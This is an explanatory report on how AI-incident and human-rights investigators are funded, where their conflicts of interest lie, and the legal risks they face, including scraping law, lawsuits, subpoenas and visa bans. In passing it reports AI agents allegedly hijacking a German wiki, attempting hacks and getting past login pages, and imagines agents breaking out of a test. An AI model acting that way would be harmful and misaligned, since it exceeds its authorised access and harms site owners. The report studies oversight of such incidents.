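Groups that investigate governments have reason not to depend on them for money. Human Rights Watch takes no government money, and Amnesty takes none for its research. Bellingcat's *Fundraising Policy* (2022) allowed government contributions on stated terms, but by February 2025 Bellingcat refused money from national governments, parties and politicians, and from institutions that merely distribute government funds. It can still accept project money from the European Commission or the United Nations, and grants from a public foundation that receives some government money but is independent of any government.

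Some critics still doubt Bellingcat's independence. Komisar (2025), in *Are Bellingcat and the OCCRP 'Independent' Media?*, calls Bellingcat and the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative reporters, "western propaganda operations" funded by governments. She adds that both use the address of an Amsterdam company that only answers phones and forwards mail. The address is weak evidence, because Bellingcat's staff all work remotely. The complaint about funding is stronger, because the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation funded by the US Congress, supported Bellingcat in earlier years. But Komisar wrote six months after Bellingcat adopted its funding ban, and a past grant doesn't make a particular finding wrong. Anyone who distrusts the donors can compare Bellingcat's photographs with the satellite images.

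The case against OCCRP is stronger. In December 2024 the French news site Mediapart and several partners reported that the US government had supplied about half of OCCRP's money over a decade and could veto senior appointments. OCCRP replied that no donor influences its reporting. It said the reporters could not cite any inaccuracy or instance of influence, and that a disgruntled former member of its network had co-written the story. This is a reasonable defence of the stories OCCRP published, but checking those stories for errors can't show whether OCCRP would have chosen other subjects with different donors.

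Private donors can attach conditions too. In 2012 Human Rights Watch accepted $470,000 from a Saudi businessman whose company it had linked to labour abuses. He stipulated that none of the money should support the organisation's work on LGBT rights in the Middle East and North Africa. Human Rights Watch returned the gift in 2020, when reporters were about to publish the story, and said it should never have accepted the money.

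Bellingcat says it chooses its topics independently, and its accounts describe most large institutional donations as unrestricted. There are exceptions, such as a 2024 grant of $218,129 from the Surgo Foundation to set up a "financial investigations team", listed in Grantable's *Bellingcat US Inc*, a profile drawn from tax filings. Funding such a team makes Bellingcat more likely to look into money laundering than, say, pollution, though Bellingcat can reasonably reply that the donor doesn't pick the team's suspects.

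Bellingcat's 15 percent cap is more useful than a general commitment to independence because an outsider can test it. According to Impala's *Bellingcat US Inc*, the largest grant to Bellingcat's American arm was $856,000, more than half of its annual budget of about $1.6 million. The cap applies to the budget of Bellingcat as a whole, so a grant of that size would comply only if that budget were at least $5.7 million. One of the American arm's funders is Vanguard Charitable, which passes on gifts from its clients' accounts. Bellingcat keeps individual donors' names private for their safety, but it requires that its auditors know who every funder is, and it limits publicly anonymous gifts to half the budget.

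Disclose, a French investigative newsroom with five permanent employees, refuses all public funding and grants from corporate foundations, and gets nearly 80 percent of its money from individuals. Many small donors can't easily coordinate to influence a newsroom, but they might not support one larger than Disclose, or pay for a year of work on server logs that never becomes a story.

### The American aid cuts of 2025

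In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States had cancelled 83 percent of the programmes run by its foreign-aid agency, USAID. Congress had set aside $268 million that year for independent media and the free flow of information, according to Reporters Without Borders. OCCRP laid off about a fifth of its staff. There seems to be no reliable total for the groups that preserve and verify evidence of human-rights abuses, many of which received US money through intermediaries.

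A funding cut can put an investigator's evidence at risk. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab used satellite images and public records to trace Ukrainian children whom Russia had taken. After the State Department ended the lab's funding, members of Congress worried that someone had deleted the database. The department said the data was safe and briefly restored some funding so that the lab could hand its material to Europol, the EU's police agency. A funder who also controls where the evidence is stored can therefore do more damage than one who can only withdraw money.

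In *Funding Open Source Research*, a February 2025 talk, Bellingcat advised other researchers on finding money. Bellingcat itself was protected from the cut in government funding because it refuses government grants. In 2024 it raised 186 percent more than it had budgeted, mostly because of unexpected donations to its American arm, and new money from non-profits, mainly in the United States, almost quadrupled. Its income now depends more on American philanthropists, who could also withdraw their support.

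### How the Stanford Internet Observatory wound down

The Stanford Internet Observatory opened in 2019 to study the abuse of social media, with $5 million from the philanthropist Craig Newmark. Its researchers tracked foreign influence operations, election rumours and child sexual abuse material. After the 2020 election, Republicans in Congress accused them of helping the government censor conservatives. A House committee demanded documents, and the university had to pay to defend against lawsuits.

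Alex Stamos, the founding director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, stepped down in November 2023. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling the observatory. The university had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta, and had told other staff to look for jobs. Stanford denied that it was closing the group, though the group's work on elections ended. It said that work on child safety, a journal and an annual conference would continue, but that the founding grants would soon run out.

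The American Sunlight Project's *Report on Information Laundering Against Disinformation Research* (2024) describes a coordinated effort to discredit disinformation researchers and portray them as government censors. Nina Jankowicz, who co-founded the project, had been a target herself, so the report is partly testimony from an interested party. The political pressure is hard to separate from the expiring grants, because a controversial group also finds it harder to replace a donor. Stanford's prestige didn't protect the Stanford Internet Observatory, since the university had many other interests to look after. Investigators of AI incidents could be just as vulnerable.

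### Conflicts particular to AI

METR benefits from free use of AI companies' models. For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI also gave it unusually high rate limits, which let it process text much faster than an ordinary customer could. The dollar value of the free use may be modest. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, and a model cost $5 per million tokens to run (both figures are invented), reading them all once would cost $13,000. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024 and could afford that. Repeated readings would cost more, and outsiders cannot buy permission to read the transcripts.

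Social media researchers learned the danger of depending on a company's tools. Many of them tracked false stories on Facebook with CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool that Meta owned and closed in August 2024, during a major election year. In a letter published by the Observatory on Information and Democracy (2024), researchers warned that the decision endangered their work. Investigators can reduce this risk by keeping the data they collect and learning to use several developers' models.

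Dependence on access can also affect how a report presents its findings. METR discloses that, besides the agreed removals, it changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after feedback from OpenAI. Much of that feedback may have improved the report, and human-rights groups also show their findings to the accused before publication. But readers can't tell when a paragraph has been softened, as they can when a redaction is marked. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, four companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. METR could make feedback easier to judge by publishing the changes each company requested and stating which ones METR accepted.

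The wiki researchers took the opposite approach. OpenAI complained that they and Reuters had refused to show it the report before publication, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. This avoided the risk that OpenAI would delay or soften the report, but it also lost the researchers a chance to catch mistakes and gave OpenAI a plausible reason not to answer on the first day. A sensible middle course would have been to send the company a list of factual claims, with a fixed deadline and no right to approve the text.

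METR's funding also raises a conflict of interest. Its donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has bought Anthropic shares, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. A report that embarrasses OpenAI could in principle benefit people who own part of a competitor. There is no sign that any of these donors has tried to influence METR's findings, and wealthy people who care about AI risk often have money in AI. Still, any report about a company in which donors have a stake, or about its rivals, should briefly disclose the conflict.

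METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual staff at AI laboratories, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though this rule doesn't mention investors. METR (2026) also sorts information, including details of its funding and relationships with laboratories, into six levels of confidentiality, so outsiders can't assume that its public list is complete. METR also receives government funding. Britain's AI Security Institute supports it, and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical advice, which would matter if METR ever had to investigate either of them.

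Staff often move between developers and evaluators because both need people who understand how companies train models. Barnes wrote that METR competes directly with laboratories for talent. Someone who used to work at OpenAI may know which log to ask for, but may also have friends or shares there. An investigator who hopes to join OpenAI next year also has a reason to be lenient, which is harder to disclose than a past job because it won't appear in a financial statement.

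Investigators could borrow simple conflict-of-interest rules from newsrooms. *Editorial standards and ethics*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer, bars staff from owning AI-focused funds or individual shares in companies they cover. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company. Investigators could add a waiting period of perhaps a year before joining a company they have investigated. Some good candidates would then refuse the job, which would matter in a small field.

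Kumar and colleagues, who compiled the Agent Incident Registry, disclose a more ordinary conflict of interest. Their employer sells agent-security products, so it benefits if customers think agents are dangerous. Readers can check each entry against its source, but the choice of what counts as an incident is harder to check. The registry leaves out audits of biased answers and older kinds of software that rank people for benefits, so the welfare model that Lighthouse Reports examined in Rotterdam wouldn't qualify. There are good technical reasons to limit a registry to agents, but the limit also matches what the employer sells. Kumar and colleagues planned a corrections process independent of the employer, but it wasn't working when they froze the data in September 2026.

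### Which incidents get an investigation

Even investigators with no conflicts of interest can work on only a few cases, and the easiest cases to investigate are not a representative sample. Human-rights investigators have long had this problem. An air strike in a city where many people have phones leaves dozens of videos, but people in most of Tigray could post almost nothing about the war after Ethiopia's government cut off phones and the internet there in November 2020. A map of verified videos would have made the region look much safer than it was.

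Investigators of AI incidents depend just as heavily on where records survive. The volunteers who followed up on the German wiki also searched for phrases that OpenAI's agents had used, so they were most likely to find more of OpenAI's agents. Suppose two companies each caused 50 incidents, and investigators could find 40 percent of the first company's but only 10 percent of the second's. The public count would be 20 to 5, and the first company would appear to have caused four times as many incidents.

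Language adds to the imbalance. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and sometimes relied on English summaries of events elsewhere. They don't record the language or country of an incident, so nobody can measure what they missed. They did measure how much their results depend on a few publishers. Someone suffered real harm in 24 percent of the 336 records in their main group. That share rises to 31 percent without the 75 records that came from one researcher's website, and to 40 percent without the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues sensibly refuse to use their figures to rank companies or estimate how often agents fail.

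Funders probably also affect which incidents get investigated. Several of the groups that study AI incidents grew out of a movement concerned with losing control of advanced AI. They and their donors worry about events like a swarm of agents breaking out of a test. They may be less interested in a benefits office that wrongly cuts off a few hundred people, although those people are easier to identify and the harm to them is more certain. Ties to companies can create blind spots too. Poulson (2023), a critic of the technology industry, reported that even Amnesty had partnered with what he described as a "beta test-bed" of the data company Palantir.

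Bias in which cases get investigated matters when someone uses a collection of cases to compare companies or set priorities. It doesn't make a well-supported attribution wrong. If the evidence shows that OpenAI ran the agents on a wiki, that finding holds even if nobody investigated a competitor's agents. Investigators could reduce the bias by choosing a few hundred old wikis at random, searching each one for any developer's agents, and reporting how many had none. They could also publish a list of the tips they turned down, with reasons, after removing anything that identifies a victim.

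### Other ways to pay

A pooled fund would break the link between a company's payment and an investigation of that company. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, similarly treats its main corporate funding as general support, which a company can't reserve for a particular programme, according to its *Transparency and Governance* page. This protects individual projects better than it protects the institution. If most of the money comes from one industry, the fund's managers know that a very unpopular investigation could upset several contributors at once. According to *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI instead caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10 percent of its total, which is practical only for organisations that can raise the other 90 percent elsewhere. FAR.AI also says it has turned down contracts that would restrict its right to publish.

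With a compulsory levy, companies couldn't stop paying when they disliked a report. The United States already funds its auditing watchdog, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, through fees on listed companies and on brokers. For AI investigations, a levy of 0.01 percent on combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $10 million, more than METR spent in 2024. The drawbacks are political, because a legislature would have to pass the levy, companies would lobby over the rate, and somebody would have to decide which investigators to fund. If the government appointed the people making that decision, it could withhold money from its critics without interfering in any report.

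Publishing contracts is much cheaper and needs no new law. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes a list of its paid work, which includes projects for xAI and Anthropic. A fuller disclosure would give the fee, the research question, who could see drafts and what each side could remove. METR already publishes most of this for its OpenAI inquiry. Companies may refuse to hire an evaluator who discloses so much, and disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Readers who learn that a company paid for a report still have to guess how much to discount it. Even so, it is hard to think of a good reason to keep the terms of a public investigation secret.

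A standing public body could solve the problem of access. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Congress funds it, and it can subpoena records. Manufacturers help gather the facts because they know the aircraft best, but they don't take part in the analysis. In 2024 Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation into a door panel that had blown off one of its planes, so the board restricted the company's access to information about the case. An AI equivalent could have ordered OpenAI to preserve the deactivated model and decided for itself whether to examine the weeks before 26 June.

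Public bodies have weaknesses too. In 2025 President Trump removed the vice-chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, and the White House proposed abolishing the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents. Full crash investigations usually take a year or more, and in that time an AI developer may replace a model several times. A national body would also struggle to obtain logs from a foreign company. It would be a poor choice to investigate its own government's use of AI in war, because it would have a conflict of interest and the records are secret. Those cases would still require private groups with funding that the government couldn't withdraw.

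## Legal risks to investigators

Investigators can face lawsuits, criminal charges or deportation even if they take no money from companies or governments. Some of these risks arise as soon as an investigator starts downloading data, and others only after someone powerful objects to the findings. The law differs between countries, and the best-documented disputes come from the United States.

### Gathering public data

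Most countries have computer-misuse laws that make it a crime to access a computer system without permission. Reading and copying public pages is usually safe. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that scraping public data (copying it with software) does not break the federal hacking law, according to Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says That Scraping Public Data Off A Website* (2022). The ruling favoured hiQ, a company that had scraped LinkedIn profiles, but later that year a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Scrapers can therefore face legal trouble for breaching a website's terms of service even if they have broken no hacking law.

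Investigators of an AI incident may be tempted to test systems themselves as well as read the evidence. The statistics page at Vanderbilt University that recorded agents' queries also exposed somebody's access key. Trying the key to see what the agents could have reached would probably count as unauthorised access, and so would repeating an agent's hacking attempt on a live website to check whether it works. Asking the site's owner to run the test or give written permission is much safer.

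Investigators may also be responsible for what their own AI agents do. Techdirt's *9th circuit* page reports that in the summer of 2026 the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, decided that under the hacking law a person does the "accessing", not the agent. It can be difficult to work out which person, but if a volunteer tells an agent to search the web for traces and it gets past a login page, the volunteer is an obvious candidate.

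### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

In July 2023 Elon Musk's X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that publishes critical reports on social media companies. X alleged that CCDH had scraped posts in breach of X's terms and had used another organisation's login to search X data at an analytics company. X also alleged that the resulting reports had cost it "tens of millions" of dollars in advertising, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*.

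Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed X's suit in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024) on 25 March 2024. X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the Center's reports were false. Courthouse News quotes Breyer as writing that X wanted "to have it both ways", because it avoided the burdens of a defamation claim while seeking damages for harm to its reputation. He also applied California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets judges dismiss strategic lawsuits against public participation early. These are weak claims brought to silence critics.

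X appealed. It says the case is about data security and, in a filing quoted in MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024), calls its claims "vanilla" breach of contract and interference. The argument has some merit, because X's users have an interest in limits on who copies their posts, and a contract would mean little if anyone could break it and then claim free speech as a defence. But X wanted compensation for losing advertisers after CCDH criticised it, not for the cost of a data leak. The Knight First Amendment Institute, EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union told the courts that companies could use contract law to punish critics if X won.

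Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that, at the appeal hearing, one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

Another judge in California dismissed X's contract claims against Bright Data, a company that sells scraping tools. He wrote that selling such tools "is not inherently fraudulent", according to Courthouse News. Neither ruling gives investigators general permission to scrape. A company that could show a loss from the copying itself would have a stronger case than X had against CCDH.

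### Testing a model

A chatbot's terms of use often forbid steps that a careful test requires. OpenAI's terms, for instance, have barred users from extracting answers automatically, which an investigator could breach by using a script to send the same prompt 60 times. The terms have also barred bypassing safety measures, so checking whether a known trick defeats the safeguards could be a breach too. An adult who poses as a teenager may also break rules that require users to give their true age.

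The developer is more likely to close an investigator's account than to sue. Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of film stills. Similarly, Meta closed the accounts of two New York University researchers in 2021 after demanding that they stop studying how disinformation spread on its service. An investigator who loses an account may also lose the conversations in it, so it is wise to export them after each session.

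Copy-protection law is a smaller risk than it may seem. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The office reasoned that most obstacles to this research came from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption could not remove, and that many tests did not seem to bypass a lock.

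That reasoning is reassuring for someone who only types prompts into a chatbot, but less helpful to someone who has to break encryption to examine a model inside a toy or a phone. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but testing a model for racist answers may not qualify. There seems to have been no new exemption for AI research so far, and the next regular round of exemptions should end in 2027.

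Reproducing abusive images carries far more legal risk. An investigator who tests whether an image generator will produce sexual pictures of children may commit a serious crime if the test succeeds. British law allows a defence of "legitimate reason" for possessing such an image but not for making one, and courts have treated a deliberate download as making. US federal law offers a defence to a person who has fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them. Neither defence suits an investigator who has to repeat a test many times and preserve the results.

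Human-rights investigators also come across illegal footage, but they don't create it. For illegal images of children, an investigator can record the text of other people's public requests without opening the results, and leave the images to the police or an authorised hotline. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection groups test whether models can generate such images. The scheme wouldn't help an independent group without approval.

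### Holding other people's data

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, anyone who stores information about an identifiable person needs a legal ground for doing so and should keep no more than necessary. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled that an IP address can be personal data if whoever holds it has a lawful way to have the person identified. A server log that records an AI agent's visits usually records human visitors too.

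The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki faced this problem with their own evidence, so they redacted their published copy. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* also warns readers that the original wiki publicly logs the address of anyone who visits it, including sceptics who go there to check the finding. The addresses linked to OpenAI are especially sensitive, because publishing them might expose individual employees who had only read a web page.

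Redaction keeps personal details out of what investigators publish, but the GDPR also applies to the unredacted copy they keep. They may be able to rely on a "legitimate interest" in exposing wrongdoing. The GDPR also requires EU countries to make exceptions for journalism and academic work where these are needed to protect free expression, but the exceptions vary widely. A volunteer group that is neither a newsroom nor a university may not know whether it qualifies. Either way, it helps to store addresses separately from the posts, limit who can open them and set a date to delete them.

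### Publishing a finding

Defending a defamation suit can be expensive even when the investigator's finding is right. In 2021 the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin sued Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, in London for linking him to the Wagner mercenary group. The case collapsed in 2022, and that September Prigozhin admitted founding Wagner. Higgins said the defence had cost him about £70,000.

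Investigators can easily accuse the wrong party when an AI agent is involved, because good evidence about the model may not identify the operator. English law protects a publisher who reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest, and a court may consider whether the publisher asked the accused for comment. The wiki researchers refused to show OpenAI their report before publishing it. If they had been wrong, that refusal could have weakened such a defence.

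Trade-secret law also poses a risk when the evidence contains a hidden system prompt, source code or internal test results. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive makes exceptions for free expression and for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. US federal law gives immunity to people who report suspected crimes in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but not to people who send the same document to a newspaper. Investigators who work inside a developer's offices usually sign a confidentiality agreement, and publishing more than it allows could also be a breach of contract.

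### Demands for an investigator's files

After publication, an opponent may want to see the raw evidence. WhatsApp sued NSO Group in 2019, alleging that the company had used WhatsApp to send spyware to about 1,400 devices. Citizen Lab had helped to identify victims, and NSO wanted its documents even though Citizen Lab wasn't a party to the lawsuit. Because Citizen Lab is in Canada, NSO asked the American judge, Phyllis Hamilton, for a letter rogatory, a formal request to a foreign court for help in obtaining evidence.

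In *WhatsApp Inc. et al v. NSO Group Technologies Limited et al*, NSO sought material from Citizen Lab on whether NSO's Pegasus spyware had been on the targets' devices and how Citizen Lab had decided which targets belonged to "civil society". On 26 March 2024, Judge Hamilton (2024) refused the request about the devices because WhatsApp was a more convenient source for the same information. She postponed her decision on the other request until WhatsApp explained how it meant to use the claim that the targets belonged to civil society.

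In April, NSO tried again to obtain Citizen Lab's raw work, arguing that the evidence it had received did not show how Citizen Lab reached its conclusions, according to The Intercept's *They Exposed an Israeli Spyware Firm* (2024). Mealey's *Judge Denies Letter Rogatory To Name ‘Civil Society’ Members Targeted By Spyware* (2024) reports that NSO hoped to show that the targets were terrorists and criminals. Citizen Lab replied that handing over the material would expose victims to further harassment, including from their own governments.

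Hamilton refused the demand on 2 May, calling it "plainly overbroad". She allowed NSO to renew it if it had evidence that specific people Citizen Lab counted as civil society were involved in crime or terrorism. She also refused to let NSO question a Citizen Lab researcher or obtain the laboratory's messages with WhatsApp from before the lawsuit, according to The Record.

NSO had a legitimate reason to test the evidence. Outsiders can't check how Citizen Lab classified people whose names it keeps secret, and a defendant has more reason than most to ask. But NSO sought far more information than it needed for that purpose, and the governments that the victims feared might have been its customers.

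Hamilton's orders were based on relevance, convenience and the breadth of the demand. They did not recognise a general right of researchers to keep their files secret, so Citizen Lab might have fared worse if its classification of victims had been central to the case. NSO had already obtained thousands of documents about the investigation from Meta and WhatsApp. Somebody suing a developer may one day read transcripts that investigators shared with it or notes that they typed into its chatbot. In their copyright case against OpenAI, news publishers won an order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

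In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups that had been critical of it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI-policy group Encode, at his home. Calvin said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting a California AI-safety bill that OpenAI had opposed. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted records of whom his group had talked to about the restructuring. He said he couldn't get insurance afterwards.

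OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that the company wanted to know who was funding the campaigns against it. The question was reasonable, since secret funding of critics by a rival would be relevant to the case, and Musk had once given money to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena. But OpenAI could have asked only about Musk's money and involvement. A demand for conversations with former employees affects people who may have spoken in confidence. The Midas Project, moreover, had not filed a brief in the case. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them. Calvin said that Encode had refused to hand over its messages, and no ruling seems to have forced either group to do so.

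### Visa bans and sanctions

In May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring Americans. The underlying memorandum also covered anyone "complicit" in censorship and their immediate family. That December a cable instructed consulates to check visa applicants' work histories for fact-checking, content moderation or "trust and safety" and, if they found any, to try to rule the applicant ineligible. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

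Later in December, after the European Commission had fined X, Rubio barred five people from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk about penalties under EU law. The others led non-profits: Imran Ahmed of CCDH, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German group HateAid. Ahmed was a legal permanent resident living in the country, and Rubio declared him deportable without advance notice.

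The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued over the policy in March 2026. The government's lawyers said the policy was aimed at people who helped foreign governments censor Americans. They told the court that someone who had no such connection and only argued for content moderation "has nothing to fear from this policy".

On 14 July 2026, Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy because it probably violated the First Amendment by penalising only one side of a debate. He accepted that the United States may protect its people from foreign officials who use state power to suppress their speech, but the government had not tied any of the four non-profit leaders to such power. The activities it had publicly held against them included a petition for researchers' access to platform data.

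By then the policy had led some of the coalition's foreign members to narrow their work and others to decline to speak in public or put their names on reports. The coalition had also stopped holding in-person events in the United States. As of the latest update to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) page, the government and the coalition were still arguing over the scope of the order.

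Boasberg's order did not decide whether the government could deport any particular person. Ahmed had brought his own case in New York, where a judge had temporarily blocked his detention. On 8 September 2026 Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the case, writing that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She kept the block on his detention in place for five more business days so that he could appeal. *We will not be silenced* (Sarah K, 2026), on CCDH's website, reports that the group had asked her to extend it.

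Ahmed connects the threat to CCDH's criticism of technology companies, including its study of Grok, though the government's published grounds concern hate speech and disinformation. Nobody seems to have lost a visa for tracing an AI agent. But a foreign researcher who tests whether a chatbot spreads false claims does the kind of work the December cable described, and could reasonably hesitate to publish.

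Financial sanctions can be more damaging than a visa ban. In September 2025 the United States sanctioned three Palestinian human-rights groups, Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, for helping the International Criminal Court investigate Israelis without Israel's consent. YouTube then closed their channels, removing hundreds of videos. A group that fears sanctions should keep copies of its evidence with a custodian in another country.

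### Protections and their gaps

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two promises that AI developers could make to outside researchers. A legal safe harbour would commit the company not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Both are necessary, because a company that had promised not to sue researchers could still stop their work by suspending their accounts.

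Several developers promise not to sue people who report security flaws through official channels. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, those promises did not cover most tests for harmful answers. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard promise that developers can adopt to cover good-faith AI research. These promises are voluntary, and each binds only the company that makes it, so a shop could still sue an investigator for testing its chatbot even if the developer of the underlying model has promised not to.

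Other protections come from governments:

| Protection | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy (2022) | Tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the hacking law | Companies can still sue, and a test for biased or dangerous answers may not count |
| California's anti-SLAPP law | Early dismissal of weak claims against speech, with the defendant's legal costs | Other states offer less, and federal appeals have become harder |
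| EU directive against abusive lawsuits (2024) | Early dismissal, costs and penalties, and refusal to enforce abusive judgments from outside the EU | Covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, and early dismissal only for "manifestly unfounded" claims |
| European Media Freedom Act (most rules since August 2025) | Limits on forcing journalists to reveal sources and on using spyware against them | May not cover a human-rights group or a volunteer |
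| US state shield laws | Protection for journalists' sources in most states | No federal equivalent, and definitions of a journalist vary |

EU countries had until 7 May 2026 to write the directive into national law. It could help a German group against an American developer, but it would not cover a purely domestic dispute unless national law went further.

California's anti-SLAPP protection has become weaker in federal court. On 9 October 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled that defendants can't immediately appeal when a judge rejects their anti-SLAPP motion (Haynes Boone, *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal*, 2025). A small non-profit may then have to pay for the rest of the case before an appeal court reviews that decision. Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* (2025) notes that state courts now give significantly stronger protection.

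A company may also be able to sue in another country. X sued Media Matters, an American watchdog, in Ireland over an article that X calls defamatory. A California judge ordered X to stop, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

Rules that protect journalists' sources are designed for people who pass information to a reporter in confidence, so they suit AI investigations imperfectly. A victim who lets a laboratory copy her phone may count as a source if the laboratory works with a newspaper, but perhaps not otherwise. Groups without a newsroom should therefore decide, before they collect anything, which details they can avoid recording.

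### Would protection shelter attackers?

Companies have a serious argument against a broad exemption, because attackers and data thieves can also call their work research. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through an academic's personality-quiz app, which told users that it was for research. Hacking law and terms of service also protect the people human-rights groups want to help. EPIC reports that the court in WhatsApp's case held NSO liable for violating the federal hacking law, a similar California law and WhatsApp's terms. X had used the same federal law and its own terms against CCDH.

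These cases show that judges can distinguish some kinds of conduct without relying on labels. NSO sent code through WhatsApp's servers to get information from strangers' phones, while CCDH searched and copied posts. A law could protect people who test their own accounts or have the owner's consent, provided they avoid damage and collect little personal data. Such a law would not protect NSO. It would not protect the personality quiz app either, because the app also took data from users' friends without their consent.

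Portugal adopted a conditional defence of this kind for security researchers in December 2025. They must report flaws promptly, do no harm and seek no profit beyond their normal pay. Within ten days of the repair, they must also delete the data they obtained. A similar deletion rule could require an incident investigator to destroy evidence just as a dispute begins. A version for AI incidents could let investigators deposit a sealed copy with a court or an archive.

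Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is much harder, because a developer has to decide quickly and a researcher's prompts may look exactly like an attacker's. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts in a month for trying to get instructions for a weapon, and 50 belong to researchers. If it waited for an appeal before suspending anyone, it would leave the other 9,950 accounts open. If the 50 researchers registered in advance, the company could exempt them, but it could also answer their questions more carefully than other users' questions.

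Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted organisations could help decide whose accounts deserve protection. Such an organisation could also keep the list of protected researchers secret and confirm a name only after the company had suspended the account. The researcher would lose a few days, but the company would not know in advance who was testing it. An attacker might still lie to get onto the list, but would have to supply a real name and a research plan, so it would be easier to use a stolen access key, as the criminals in Anthropic's report did.

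## How courts treat open-source findings

Courts also encounter open-source investigators' work as evidence in other people's cases, which raises three easily confused questions. Judges first decide whether they may consider the evidence at all (admissibility). They or a jury then decide how much it proves (weight). A video can be admissible and still prove little if nobody knows who filmed it. The court must also decide whom the other side may question about the evidence.

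Some international judges have been sceptical of open sources, but Murray and colleagues found that they objected mostly to reports by human-rights groups that relied on unnamed people. One decision called such material "anonymous hearsay". Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, and judges object to it because nobody can question the person who made it. This objection applies less to first-hand footage. In an AI case, the agents' saved posts on the German wiki would resemble the footage, while a news story quoting unnamed insiders would resemble the reports.

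### Different courts, different rules

International courts have professional judges and few rules that keep evidence out. *Putting Principles into Practice* (Minogue, Allen and colleagues) reports that in earlier decisions, judges in The Hague expected a party to show that a video was authentic when offering it. Judges there now tend to let the parties submit everything during the trial, and the judges assess it at the end. English and American courts are stricter, partly because a jury might give a dramatic but unreliable video too much weight.

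| Proceedings | May the evidence be heard? | Who weighs it? | Who can be questioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International criminal cases | Usually | Judges | Witnesses at trial, but nobody when judges decide on an arrest warrant |
| Human-rights cases in Strasbourg | Almost always | Judges | Rarely anyone, since governments argue mostly on paper |
| English criminal trials | If it is relevant and appears authentic, unless it would make the trial unfair | Usually a jury | Witnesses and experts |
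| US federal trials | If a jury could reasonably find it authentic; expert opinion must also be reliable | Usually a jury | Witnesses and experts, often before the trial as well |

The American test for authenticity, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, is usually fairly easy to meet, but prosecutors failed to meet it in *United States v. Vayner* (2014). They offered a printout of what they said was the defendant's profile page on the Russian social network VK. An appeals court overturned the conviction because other people knew the details on the page and could have created it. An agent that calls itself "OpenAIResearcher" on a wiki presents the same difficulty.

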